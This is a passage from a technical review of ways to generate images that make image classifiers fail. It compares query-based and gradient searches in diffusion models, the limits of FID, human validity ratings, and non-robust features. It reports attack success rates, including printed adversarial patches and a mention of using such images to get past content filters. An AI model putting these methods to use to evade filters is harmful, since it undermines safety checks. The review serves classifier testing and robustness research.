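With 720 queries, the estimated gradient led to lower accuracy and lower FID than the best substitute attack. The unaltered photographs have a high FID of 57.8, mainly because a thousand images are too few to estimate the covariance of Inception's 2,048 features. The increase over that baseline is therefore more informative than the FID itself. The increase was 1.8 for the estimated gradient and 14.2 for APA.

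Some of this gap may arise because the query-based search stops changing the latent at each stage as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. A substitute attack gets no such signal from the classifier under test, so it has to keep going to make transfer likely.

The last two rows of the table show the best of six ways to use the queries. The worst, SimBA, changes one number in the latent at a time and keeps the change if the score rises. After 720 queries, the classifier's average accuracy was still 70.8 percent. A method from *Prior Convictions* that carries information from one gradient estimate to the next lowered it to 16.7 percent. Plain random directions did better, at 12.6 percent, although the *Prior Convictions* method had easily beaten them in pixel space. Perhaps too few updates fit into each stage for the carried information to help.

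### Changing the prompt as well

During this search, the prompt names the correct class, so every denoising step pulls the image back toward that class. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional example whose three classes are Gaussians. With eight queries per step, the estimated gradient fooled the classifier in only 10 percent of runs, and a substitute's gradient in 29 percent. Chen and colleagues therefore tried two ways of changing the prompt's influence.

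One method adds a push toward the runner-up class. At each step, the diffusion model makes an extra noise prediction for a prompt that names the runner-up, and the sampler adds the difference between this prediction and the unprompted one. Identifying the runner-up takes one more classifier query per step. The stronger setting uses a weight of 2.5, the same as for the correct class. Across the six search methods and both query budgets, this setting lowered accuracy by a further 5.6 to 15.3 points but raised FID by 5.4 to 9.3.

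The other method searches for a better prompt embedding, the list of vectors that encodes the prompt. It applies 60 small random changes to the original embedding, estimates the gradient from the classifier's answers, and takes one signed step. This lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised FID by at most 0.7.

The second method looks much better in this comparison, but it uses 61 extra queries at each of the five denoising steps. The largest gain was 24.6 points, for SimBA, which had the most room to improve. The results for the best search method are less favourable.

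| Version of the best search method | Queries per image | Average accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent only | up to 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Latent, weaker push toward runner-up | up to 365 | 14.6% | 62.8 |
| Latent, stronger push toward runner-up | up to 365 | 11.7% | 67.5 |
| Latent and prompt embedding | up to 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |
| Latent only | up to 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |

For this search method, using the extra queries on the latent works better than using them on the prompt and gives a slightly lower FID. Pushing toward the runner-up makes sense mainly when queries are scarce.

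Neither change to the prompt works well without the latent search. A ResNet-50's accuracy was still 85.2 percent with the push alone, at its weaker setting, and 67.9 percent with the embedding search alone. In the two-dimensional example, by contrast, adding the push raised the success rate from 10 to 100 percent. That example illustrates how the prompt can undo the search, but it does not reliably show how large the effect is on images.

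Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the push can introduce features of the runner-up class. This creates the same labelling problem as NatADiff's joint prompts.

### Estimated, borrowed and true gradients

The comparison leaves out an obvious baseline, the same search with the tested classifier's true gradient. For every substitute attack, Chen and colleagues average the results over substitutes other than the tested classifier, and their supplement doesn't include a run with true gradients either. The results therefore show that an estimate of the tested classifier's gradient can beat an exact gradient from a different classifier, but not how much accuracy or image quality the search loses by using an estimate instead of the true gradient.

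The DiffAttack paper partly answers this, because it uses the same image set and also reports results for when the substitute is the tested classifier itself. The table shows the remaining accuracy for the six classifiers that supply gradients in the paper's main comparison.

| Classifier | DiffAttack, true gradient | DiffAttack, substitutes' gradients | Estimated gradient, 720 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
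| ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 37.5% | 10.3% |
| VGG-19 | 2.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 1.8% | 35.3% | 9.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 13.9% | 34.5% | 5.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 1.9% | 47.8% | 22.4% |
| Swin-B | 9.9% | 40.2% | 22.4% |

The averages are about 6, 39 and 13 percent. So most of the benefit of an open classifier seems to come from information about the right network, and a few hundred queries recover most of that information. The comparison is rough because the first column comes from a different study, and DiffAttack uses a different objective and has no fixed limit on how far the latent can move. Such differences must be why the estimated gradient did better than DiffAttack's true gradient on Inception-v3.

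APA shows a similar gap. When a ResNet-50 supplied the gradient, Jiang and colleagues fooled that network on 99.7 percent of images and nine others on 88.0 percent on average. Reaching 88 percent required measures against overfitting to the ResNet-50. The simplest version of the attack fooled the ResNet-50 on 96.8 percent of images and the other networks on 48.3 percent. Mixing the final image with estimates from intermediate denoising steps, then randomly resizing and brightening the result, raised the rate on the other networks to 62.4 percent but lowered the rate on the ResNet-50 to 92.1 percent.

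The results also depend on the choice of substitute, which an average over all substitutes hides. The other classifiers had an average accuracy of 22.2 percent on DiffAttack images made with a ConvNeXt, but 65.4 percent on those made with an Inception-v3. The ConvNeXt's gradient reduced Swin-B's accuracy to 11.4 percent, which is nearly as low as with Swin-B's own gradient and half the accuracy with the estimated gradient. However, image quality suffered, with an FID of 73.3. A tester who knows a good substitute may therefore not need any queries, at least if image quality is unimportant.

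The supplement contains many automated measures of image quality but no human ratings. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) collected such ratings for DiffAttack and five other attacks, using images made against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Participants rated each image from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). In the DiffAttack study, real photographs averaged 1.00 and the attack's images averaged −1.39. The automated measures ranked the six attacks in almost the opposite order from the participants. The small rise in FID for the estimated gradient is therefore weak evidence that people would find images made with it realistic.

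### The risk of hidden perturbations

A better estimate is closer to the classifier's gradient, including whatever in that gradient leads to hidden perturbations, so working without access to the weights does not prevent them. Because η is not zero, the search follows a slightly blurred version of the gradient, averaged over random noise around the current latent. Like NatADiff's averaging over crops and rotations, this could weaken such perturbations. But in their work on limited queries, Ilyas and colleagues used the same kind of blurred estimate directly on pixels. They made a classifier give a label of their choice to 99.2 percent of images without changing any pixel value by more than 5 percent of its range.

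Searching in the latent should help somewhat, because later denoising steps can remove faint patterns. But the last stage of the search comes after the final denoising step, so any pattern it adds goes straight to the decoder. Chen and colleagues say the changes mainly affect fine textures, such as those of a licence plate or the ground. A tester can see a texture change in a side-by-side comparison and still find nothing to describe.

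The FID results fit this concern. Raising the limit per stage from 0.02 to 0.1 reduced the average accuracy of two classifiers from 78.9 to 22.4 percent, while FID rose only from 57.7 to 59.9. Either small visible changes are enough to fool these classifiers, or many of the changes are hard to see, and it isn't possible to tell which from FID.

Some evidence counts against the second explanation. The search with 720 queries lowered average accuracy on four adversarially trained classifiers from 83.2 to 9.6 percent. An attack that relied on small pixel changes should have done worse against them. But all four classifiers date from 2018 or earlier, and training against one kind of small change does not guarantee protection against others.

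Purifying the images with DiffPure and testing them on classifiers not used in the search would be more informative. Collins and colleagues applied both checks to NatADiff, but Chen and colleagues report neither.

One of the researchers' comparison methods uses only labels. It starts from an image of another class and moves back toward the original photograph, staying just on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. Many of its images returned to the correct class when the researchers saved them with the usual 256 brightness levels per colour. Extra queries moved the images even closer to the boundary, so the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 37.9 percent with 360 queries to 45.2 percent with 7,200.

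## How much realism each method gives up

Sampling an unmodified generator and keeping the images the classifier gets wrong stays closer to the generator's normal output than any other method that produces only failures. But published measurements don't support a general rule that gradients reduce realism and black-box search preserves it. A text search also leaves the generator's normal output as soon as it rewrites the prompt. Gradient methods also differ widely in realism. Volunteers judged 76 percent of DiG-IN's images realistic and 40 percent of DVCE's.

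Nobody can compute how probable an image is among all real photographs, so researchers use substitute measures. The table shows how four of these measures would typically respond to three altered photographs of a minivan.

| Measure | Hidden perturbation | The same minivan in snow | A sharp picture of something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Often changes little, but can rise a lot | Rises | Changes little if such images are rare |
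| Similarity to the source image | Stays high | Falls | Usually falls |
| No-reference quality score | Changes little | Can rise or fall | Can be high |
| People name the object | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Of these checks, only asking people reliably separates the snow scene from the wrong object. But people also accept the image with the hidden perturbation, so a tester needs a separate check for that, such as purifying the image.

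### What FID responds to

FID summarises each set of images by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its Inception features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. For a single feature with standard deviation σ, this is just (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If adding snow raises it by 2 in every image, it contributes 4 to FID, however recognisable the objects are. If a faint pattern raises it by 0.1 in half the images and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, it contributes about 0.00002. But a faint pattern can also add about 20 to FID if it shifts each of Inception's 2,048 features by 0.1 in the same direction in every image.

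Inception learned its features by classifying ImageNet photographs, and this affects what FID measures. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) shows that matching how often the top ImageNet labels occur in the real and generated sets can lower FID substantially without improving the images. In one example, the generator FastGAN had about the same FID as StyleGAN2, although people rated FastGAN's images worse.

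ImageNet classifiers share many errors, so Inception will often misclassify an image that fools another classifier. Because FID is computed from Inception's features, even perfectly realistic failures would tend to raise it. The hard photographs in ImageNet-A are real, yet their FID to ordinary ImageNet photographs was 56.6, probably in part for this reason.

Small samples also make FID unreliable. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reports that FID usually requires more than 50,000 images and warns that smaller samples overestimate it. Most studies of classifier failures use one or two thousand. The size of the error depends on the generator. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) compares two separately trained generators of identical design and finds that their FID ranking depends on the number of images.

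FID can also disagree with other ways of comparing images. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID rates diffusion models' pictures of faces worse than people do. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), a trained classifier easily separated sets of images that had similar FIDs and that people could not tell apart.

Finally, an FID is hard to interpret without knowing its reference set. Song, Go and Jung compare edited images with the original photographs, so an attack that changed nothing would score zero. In Chen and colleagues' tables, the unaltered photographs score 57.8. An FID of 22 indicates a visible change by Song, Go and Jung's measure, but by Chen and colleagues' it would imply that the attacked images were far more realistic than the original photographs.

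### The September 2026 comparison

Song, Go and Jung compared their text-based edit search, Adversarial Scenario Attack, with eight other attacks on the same 1,000 photographs. The eight include DiffAttack, which uses gradients, and AdvFlow, which uses only the classifier's answers and barely alters the image. CGAttack and MCGAttack also query the classifier, but start from information learned on substitute networks.

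Similarity measures how alike the original and altered images are in the feature space of DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. Identical images score 1. The last column is the average failure rate on the ten classifiers that did not guide the search, calculated here from the published figures.

| Method | Classifier that guided the search | FID | Similarity | Failure rate on ten others |
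|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit search | Swin-B | 60.6 | 0.78 | 53% |
| DiffAttack | Swin-B | 52.7 | 0.75 | 55% |
| Edit search | ViM | 59.9 | 0.80 | 49% |
| DiffAttack | ViM | 51.9 | 0.76 | 52% |
| Edit search | ConvNeXt | 62.0 | 0.78 | 54% |
| DiffAttack | ConvNeXt | 71.8 | 0.63 | 74% |
| AdvFlow | Each of the three | 22–23 | 0.98 | about 5% |
| CGAttack | Each of the three | 72–95 | 0.95–0.96 | 13–14% |
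| MCGAttack | Each of the three | 76–78 | 0.93–0.94 | 20–21% |

With Swin-B or ViM, the edit search and DiffAttack transferred about equally well. DiffAttack, which follows a gradient, had the better (lower) FID, while the black-box edit search had the better (higher) similarity. With ConvNeXt, the edit search did better on both measures, but DiffAttack fooled many more of the other classifiers. DiffAttack's FID varies by 20 points with the choice of classifier, twice the largest gap between the two methods. So these figures don't show that following a gradient gives up more realism than searching over text.

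They don't show the opposite either. The edit search changes backgrounds and weather on purpose, and successful changes raise FID and lower similarity. Some of its FID is probably also small-sample error. An attack that leaves the photographs almost unchanged has little of this error, because its images and the reference set contain the same random selection of scenes. The error grows as the edited images become less like their originals.

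AdvFlow's FID is low mainly because it changed images so little. Even the classifiers that guided it failed on only 5 to 10 percent of its images. A method can always improve its FID by changing images less and fooling the classifier less often, so FIDs are comparable only at similar success rates.

Images from CGAttack and MCGAttack stay very similar to the originals but have the highest FIDs in the table, so a high FID doesn't necessarily mean a large visible change. The cause may be the visible noise and colour artefacts that Song, Go and Jung describe in several of the attacks they compared, or patterns designed to disturb classifiers may also disturb Inception, which is itself a classifier. *FLD+* (2024) notes that compression and resizing can also shift FID considerably.

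The same study reports five no-reference scores from networks that predict how people would rate a picture's technical quality or appeal, without comparing it to the original. These scores often rank the methods differently from FID. DiffAttack scores best on three of the five, and ACA, another attack that uses a substitute's gradient, scores best on the other two. The edit search beats DiffAttack on one. AdvFlow, which has the lowest FID and the highest similarity, does worse than these three methods on all five.

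A diffusion model may simply produce sharper, better-lit pictures than the photographs it started from. The comparison doesn't include scores for the unaltered photographs, so it's unclear whether AdvFlow damaged them or they scored poorly to begin with. Because ImageNet photographs often have low resolution, uneven lighting and artefacts, Fazlija and colleagues define realism relative to the photographs an attack starts from. They ask that people's average rating of the altered images, on a five-point scale, stay within 0.2 points of the average for the originals, so images can also fail by looking too polished.

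DiffAttack failed that test by a wide margin, despite scoring high on quality in the later study. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Fazlija and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier, which may take larger changes to fool. They also tried replacing human raters with GPT-4o, which consistently flagged the altered images for only four of the six attacks. This is some reason to be cautious about the edit search, whose only check on naturalness is a much smaller language model.

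However, a tester doesn't necessarily need images that look unmodified. A slightly artificial image of a minivan in the snow can still reveal a real weakness in the classifier, as long as it clearly shows a minivan.

### Asking people what the picture shows

Software engineers have studied this question more directly, but they use "valid" differently. They call an image valid if people can recognise any of the classifier's classes in it, so a 5 that has turned into a clear 1 is valid. They ask separately whether the image has kept its original label. Below, "recognisable" means what they call valid, and "valid" describes only images that keep their label.

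*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared five tools that generate misclassified images. Each tool produced 100 images for MNIST and 100 for a set of house-number photographs, all starting from the digit 5. Four of the tools also produced 20 pizza images each for ImageNet. Two of 220 crowd workers assessed each image, and the researchers discarded images on which the two disagreed about whether any class was recognisable. The label columns below count only recognisable images.

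| Tool | What it changes | MNIST: recognisable | MNIST: kept label | House numbers: recognisable | House numbers: kept label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Pixels, slightly | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| DeepXplore | Pixels, more heavily | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| Sinvad | Latent of an autoencoder | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of an adversarial network | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
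| DeepJanus | Vector outline of the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Sinvad's house numbers show that recognisability can be misleading. People could read 90 percent of them, but only 9 percent of the readable ones still showed a 5. For most of the other readable ones, the classifier's new label may well have been correct.

DLFuzz preserves labels best on MNIST, where its small pixel changes are nearly invisible. It uses the classifier's internal activations, whereas Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus use only its outputs, so the tools with the least access to the classifier are not the best at preserving labels. The kind of change a tool makes seems to matter more, and the changes least likely to alter the label can reveal the least about the classifier's weaknesses to visible changes.

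Half of DLFuzz's house-number images lost their label, which is surprising because the tool altered them only slightly. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and workers may have misread some of them even before the changes. The study didn't include unaltered photographs as a control, so its results don't distinguish such misreadings from damage done by the tools.

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, which reject an image if an autoencoder trained on real data reconstructs it poorly. The validators agreed with people 78 percent of the time on whether an image was recognisable. On ImageNet they accepted every image, although the workers had rejected four of the ten Sinvad images they agreed on. The autoencoders could rebuild textures and colours even when the whole picture made no sense to people.

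*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, which Riccio wrote with Maryam, Biagiola and Stocco, compares generators using the same search method. A genetic algorithm mutates and recombines latents until the classifier's label changes, guided only by the classifier's output probabilities. The team ran it with an autoencoder, an adversarial network and a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, from up to 100 starting images per task. They then had 364 people judge the results.

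The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion. Each cell shows how many images the classifier got wrong, followed by how many of those still showed the right class according to both judges.

| Task | Small initial steps | Large initial steps |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 44, of which 6 valid | 87, of which 12 valid |
| House numbers | 66, of which 15 valid | 95, of which 4 valid |
| CIFAR-10 | 78, of which 29 valid | 87, of which 37 valid |
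| ImageNet, teddy bear | 86, of which 39 valid | 87, of which 46 valid |
| ImageNet, pizza | 71, of which 65 valid | 73, of which 63 valid |

For house numbers, larger steps raised the apparent success rate from 69 to 100 percent, but the number of valid failures fell from 15 to 4. For CIFAR-10 and teddy bears, both rose. Across all three generators and five tasks, the share of failures that were valid fell in eight of the 15 comparisons, rose in five and stayed the same in two. Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger steps speed up the search without clearly harming validity.

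This finding is weaker than it sounds because the search doubles its step whenever it stops making progress, so a search that starts with small steps can end with large ones. The search also limits every latent to the range seen in training or sampling, which the team found essential for keeping images recognisable. The experiment suggests that the search can take larger steps inside a safe region, but the team did not test what happens outside it.

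The choice of generator mattered more. On CIFAR-10 with large steps, Stable Diffusion produced 37 valid failures, compared with 5 for the adversarial network and 4 for the autoencoder. On MNIST, Stable Diffusion produced only 12, compared with 42 for the adversarial network and 36 for the autoencoder. Stable Diffusion was trained mainly on colour photographs and was less suited to small grey digits.

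Mixing two classes raises another difficulty. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mimicry, a tool that blends an image's StyleGAN latent with one from the class that the classifier ranks second, looking for the point where the classifier is evenly split. About 20 people per dataset then selected every class they could see in ten of the resulting images.

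On MNIST, people chose the original class 46 percent of the time and the rival class 42 percent. A classifier that gives the two classes equal probabilities on such images roughly matches people's choices, so it would be unfair to count its answer as an error. On CIFAR-10, people chose the original class 47 percent of the time and the rival 9 percent, so the classifier's even split is more clearly a mistake.

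On ImageNet, people recognised one of the ten available classes in 71 percent of cases, but the original class in only 19 percent and the rival in 6 percent. The ten classes include three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, so some of these answers may come from people who can't tell the species apart. Sinvad's images kept the original class slightly more often, at 24 percent. Weißl and colleagues think this is because Sinvad mostly blurs a real photograph, which leaves the object recognisable. But with ten images per method, the difference could easily be due to chance.

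### Trading variety for validity

Truncation can directly improve validity by pulling latents toward their average, more strongly as ψ falls below 1. Merabishvili and colleagues tested it with Mimicry's generators. On MNIST, it worked best at ψ = 0.6, where two judges accepted 20 of 25 images, compared with 17 at ψ = 0.5.

Variety stayed roughly constant under mild truncation, then dropped. On MNIST, the average perceptual distance between accepted images was 0.190 at ψ = 0.7, almost the same as without truncation, and most of the drop came between 0.7 and 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the distance stayed between 0.38 and 0.42 down to ψ = 0.6 and fell to 0.338 at 0.5. Mild truncation may therefore reduce variety very little, although a distance averaged over 11 to 25 images is a rough estimate.

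Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which lowers ψ separately for each starting latent until the image passes an automatic screen. On MNIST it needed 161 starting latents to produce 15 accepted images, compared with 455 for 20 images at a fixed ψ of 0.6. Its accepted images were also the most varied, with an average distance of 0.252. The adaptive version improved both validity and variety on MNIST but brought no clear benefit on CIFAR-10.

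Truncation can even cause the failure. In another test, the researchers lowered ψ, without mixing classes, until the classifier's answer changed. On pictures of clothing, this produced 25 images from 93 starting latents, and the judges accepted all 25. So an image nearer the centre of the latent space isn't always easier to classify.

The judges saw the intended class and answered yes or no to whether the image was a valid example of it. They were more likely to agree with the intended class this way than if they had been asked to name what they saw. Average distance also doesn't show which images have disappeared. If a classifier fails on an unusual way of writing a 7, strong truncation could remove the images that would reveal the failure, while the remaining images look realistic and reasonably varied.

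### Which model failed?

Even in plain sampling, many apparent classifier failures can be the generator's mistakes. Suppose the generator draws the wrong object in 1 percent of images, and the classifier labels those images correctly but mislabels 1 percent of the rest. A program that compares labels with prompts would then count 199 apparent failures in 10,000 images, 100 of them the generator's mistakes.

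Steering can make the problem much worse, because the classifier correctly gives the class in the prompt a very low probability when an image clearly shows the wrong object, which makes the loss extremely high. Suppose this probability is 0.1 percent on pictures of the wrong object, 10 percent on pictures of the right object that the classifier gets wrong, and 95 percent on all others. Tilting the distribution with the cross-entropy loss at strength β divides each image's density by this probability raised to the power β.

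| Strength β | Apparent failure rate | Generator's share of the failures | Real classifier failures per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 91% | 23 |
| 1 | 91% | 99% | 9 |

At β = 1, the search looks about 46 times as productive as plain sampling but finds slightly fewer real failures. The best setting is in between, but the apparent failure rate can't be used to find it. These results depend on the invented probabilities. If the classifier were as confident in its own mistakes as it is about the wrong objects, the generator's share would stay at half.

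*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on real systems, although it looks for the generator's mistakes rather than the classifier's. Its method, SAGE, searches for latents, word vectors or readable prompts that produce an image without the requested object. It uses image classifiers to detect whether the object is there, and three people then check the results.

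At first, most of the high-loss images still showed the object, so the classifiers were at fault. Even when a group of strong networks classified the images, people attributed only 32.5 percent of the failures in a test of 40 searches to the generator. Liu and colleagues then added a classifier trained on outline drawings, which made the group less sensitive to texture and style and harder to fool. The generator's share of the failures rose to 77.5 percent, although the generator itself had not changed.

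In the main experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE's latent search succeeded in producing images without the intended object 100 percent of the time according to the classifiers, and 80.7 percent of the time according to people. Someone using the same search to find faults in those classifiers would therefore have collected mostly images that the classifiers had judged correctly.

An ordinary gradient search on the latent did worse for Liu and colleagues' purpose, succeeding 64.3 percent of the time when classifiers judged the results but only 12.5 percent when people did. Most of the apparent failures were the classifiers' own errors, which are what a classifier tester wants to find. However, 75 percent of the latents it found were statistical outliers, which the generator would almost never receive in normal use. Liu and colleagues also say their classifiers were sensitive to adversarial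 noise, so some of these errors may come from hidden perturbations.

Keeping latents typical does not guarantee a valid image either. Only 12.7 percent of SAGE's successful latents were outliers, but some of the typical ones still produced distorted animals or natural-looking backgrounds with no animal. With a simple prompt and random latents, Stable Diffusion 1.5 left out the object in 9.2 percent of images for five classes that SAGE had identified as fragile, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 did so in 2.7 percent.

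Searches that change only the prompt have the same problem. Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually drew both animals for "A photo of a cat and fish". When Liu and colleagues replaced "and" with "fighting", 97 percent of the images had no cat. A text search for prompts on which a cat classifier fails would rank the "fighting" prompt near the top, although the classifier would almost always be right that the image has no cat. PromptAttack takes the median over 16 images, which protects against a few bad images but not against a prompt that makes the generator get nearly all of them wrong.

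## What each method reveals about the classifier

If people agree that an image shows a crayfish, and the classifier still labels it "chainlink fence" after purification, the error comes from the classifier. The search method determines what else a tester can conclude.

### Four claims about a failure

A failure can support up to four claims:

1. It exists, so at least one valid image of a crayfish gets the wrong label.
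2. It occurs at a certain rate in a stated set of images.
3. A particular property, such as a net, causes it.
4. It will occur on the photographs that the classifier receives in use.

A valid failure found by any method shows that the classifier can fail. Estimating how often it fails requires images from a known distribution. Wiles and colleagues report that the classifier fails on 6.31 percent of images of crayfish in nets, which is a rate for the images Imagen generates from one prompt. A gradient search gives no such rate, since a 99 percent success rate would measure how often the search finds a failure. A tester who can describe the failure in words can use that description as a prompt, sample images from it and measure a rate.

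A rate on generated images is still not the rate in use, which depends on how common each kind of scene is:

rate in use = sum over scenes t of (share of t in use) × (failure rate on t).

How often the classifier makes the bee error on a camera's fly pictures depends on how many of them show flowers, and that share can't be learned from the generator. Suppose the error rates on photographs were the same as on Imagen's pictures, 0.72 percent for flies on flowers and 0.0014 percent for other flies. For a camera in a flower bed, with flowers in 90 percent of its fly pictures, the overall error rate would be about 0.65 percent. For a kitchen camera with flowers in 1 percent of its fly pictures, it would be about 0.009 percent.

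"Cause" in the third claim can mean that the flower is necessary for the error or that it is sufficient. If the phrase "it is on a flower" changes nothing except the flower, and a flower never prevents the error, then 99.8 percent of the bee errors on flower images would not have happened without the flower. Under the same assumptions, adding a flower to a correctly labelled fly image would produce the error only 0.7 percent of the time.

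*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) bases its explanations on the probability of sufficiency and stresses that people must interpret an explanation in the context in which the method generated it. A result for flies in Imagen's garden scenes may not hold for flies on a windowsill.

The most direct evidence of a cause comes from changing one property and leaving the rest alone. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (Penzel, 2026) describes doing this gradually, for example by slowly increasing a diffusion model's guidance strength, and recording where the classifier's answer flips. One test compares three networks that tell cats from dogs. The first is unbiased, the second saw only dark cats and light dogs in training, and the third saw only light cats and dark dogs.

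| Method | Rate | Cause | Occurrence in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and captioning | For the generator's images | Partly, since a phrase can change several things | Needs real photographs |
| Gradient search or guidance | None | A hypothesis | Needs real photographs |
| Controlled edits | For the edited images | Yes, if only one property changes | Needs real photographs |
| Search among real photographs | For the retrieved photographs | Partly, since properties occur together | Yes, if the collection resembles those in use |

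### Features that people cannot see

Most of the methods so far filter out invisible perturbations as a nuisance, but these perturbations may be informative. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that image datasets contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot understand and tiny changes can destroy. A classifier trained to maximise accuracy will tend to use these patterns, so a gradient that leads to an invisible change may accurately show what the classifier relies on.

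*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts an experiment in which researchers invisibly altered a photograph of, say, a dog until a classifier labeled it "cat", then added it to a new training set with that label. To a person, every image in the set had the wrong label. If the hidden patterns had been meaningless, a new network trained on the set would have learned nothing about real cats. But networks trained only on such images classified new, unaltered photographs well. Networks trained on images without these patterns, called non-robust features, were harder to fool but less accurate.

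*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the training set. In the first, only the hidden patterns predict the new label. In the second, the visible content predicts it too, but the new label doesn't match the real class, as when every dog is labeled "cat". Networks learned the hidden patterns even in the second version.

Methods that require realistic images rule out invisible changes, so they limit the search to features that people can recognise. The resulting pictures may therefore overstate how much the classifier relies on such features.

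The theory may not cover every hidden perturbation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes perturbations that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit flaws specific to one set of weights. Different networks can learn the same predictive patterns, so perturbations that use them should often fool other classifiers too. The hidden perturbations from plain guidance hardly affected other classifiers, which fits adversarial bugs better, although a weak perturbation might not transfer in any case.

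Another reply is that hidden and visible features may overlap. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with visible ones. If so, a tester may be able to find a visible counterpart for these features. Other non-robust features are independent artefacts of the dataset and would have no visible counterpart.

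Non-robust features are predictive because they occur in ordinary photographs, where they usually indicate the right class. They are unlikely to combine by chance to strongly indicate the wrong class in an otherwise clear picture. Such a combination matters if someone might create it on purpose, for instance to get a banned picture past a filter. If there is no attacker, an auditor needs to find causes of failure that occur in deployment and that someone can act on. A developer can collect more photographs of crayfish in nets, or warn users about nets, but can do neither for a pattern that nobody can see.

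Hidden features could also matter without an attacker. If a new camera or compression setting weakened them, accuracy would drop for no visible reason. The simplest test is to check the classifier against some labelled photographs from the new camera.

### What makes an image explanatory

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for a model to give another answer. An adversarial example fools the model. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, starts from the fact that both can come from the same optimisation problem. Given an input x, find the x′ that minimises

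d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), desired answer),

where d and d′ are distances and λ sets the balance between them. Some researchers had concluded that the two are the same thing under different names.

Freiesleben disagrees, using the example of a classifier that never makes a mistake. For a picture of a 3, the search would still find a similar picture that the classifier labels as a 9, and it would be a real 9. That picture is a counterfactual, which may or may not be misclassified. An adversarial example must be misclassified, so none exists for this classifier. For the same reason, an image without a true label, such as an even blend of two classes, cannot be an adversarial example.

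The second difference is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an attack works as well with a slightly larger change. Suppose a loan model ignores gender and would approve a rejected applicant if their salary were higher. An alternative that changed both salary and gender would make gender look like a cause of the rejection.

Freiesleben adds that a counterfactual becomes an explanation only when someone presents it in a form that people can understand. To explain an error, a failure image therefore needs a wrong answer from the classifier, a close comparison image that the classifier gets right, and a difference between the two that a person can understand. DiG-IN's picture of outer space labelled "space bar" has no comparison image, while a hidden perturbation has one but differs from it in a way nobody can understand. The orange minivan in the snow meets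 these requirements well because the researchers also changed its size, colour and background separately.

The result depends on the choice of distance d. Measured in pixels, a faint pattern over the whole picture is a smaller change than adding a net. A person would count the net as one change and wouldn't count the pattern at all. Freiesleben leaves open whether a better distance would produce fewer adversarial examples. Searches in a generator's latent space are in effect an attempt to answer that question.

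Two of Freiesleben's cautions apply to steering. A substitute network may not match the original closely enough to explain it, so a gradient taken from the substitute can be good enough for an attack and still give a misleading explanation. There are also often several equally close counterfactuals that suggest different causes, so one edited image rarely shows what the classifier responded to.

### From a synthetic patch to a traffic light

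Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, tested whether people can learn something useful about a classifier from images optimised with gradients. They optimised the internal activations of BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that produces images of ImageNet classes, to create a square patch covering a sixteenth of the picture. A single patch had to push a ResNet-50 toward a chosen wrong class on many photographs, at random positions and under random transformations. These conditions favour visible features over patterns tuned to exact pixels.

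Patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network mistakes a bee with colourful balls for a fly. But the patches might have worked through what the researchers call "hidden motifs" instead. To find out, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's classification changed from "bee" with 55 percent confidence to "fly" with 97 percent.

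The gradient revealed an effect of traffic lights that few people would have guessed, but the evidence is narrow. For most hypotheses, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects, and they show only the six photographs out of 50 in which the pasted object most increased the classifier's score for the wrong class. These examples show that the failure exists and make the proposed cause plausible, but they don't show how often it occurs. Pasting in unrelated objects of the same size would help separate the effect of coloured circles from that of clutter. The researchers call the evaluation a proof of concept.

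They also tested the patches outside the computer by printing the best ten of 100 and photographing each beside nine objects that the network had recognised without a patch. The network's average confidence in the wrong class was 31 percent, more than half of what the patches had achieved digitally. An attacker could therefore use some of them, though nobody would come across one by accident.

### Can people identify a planted fault?

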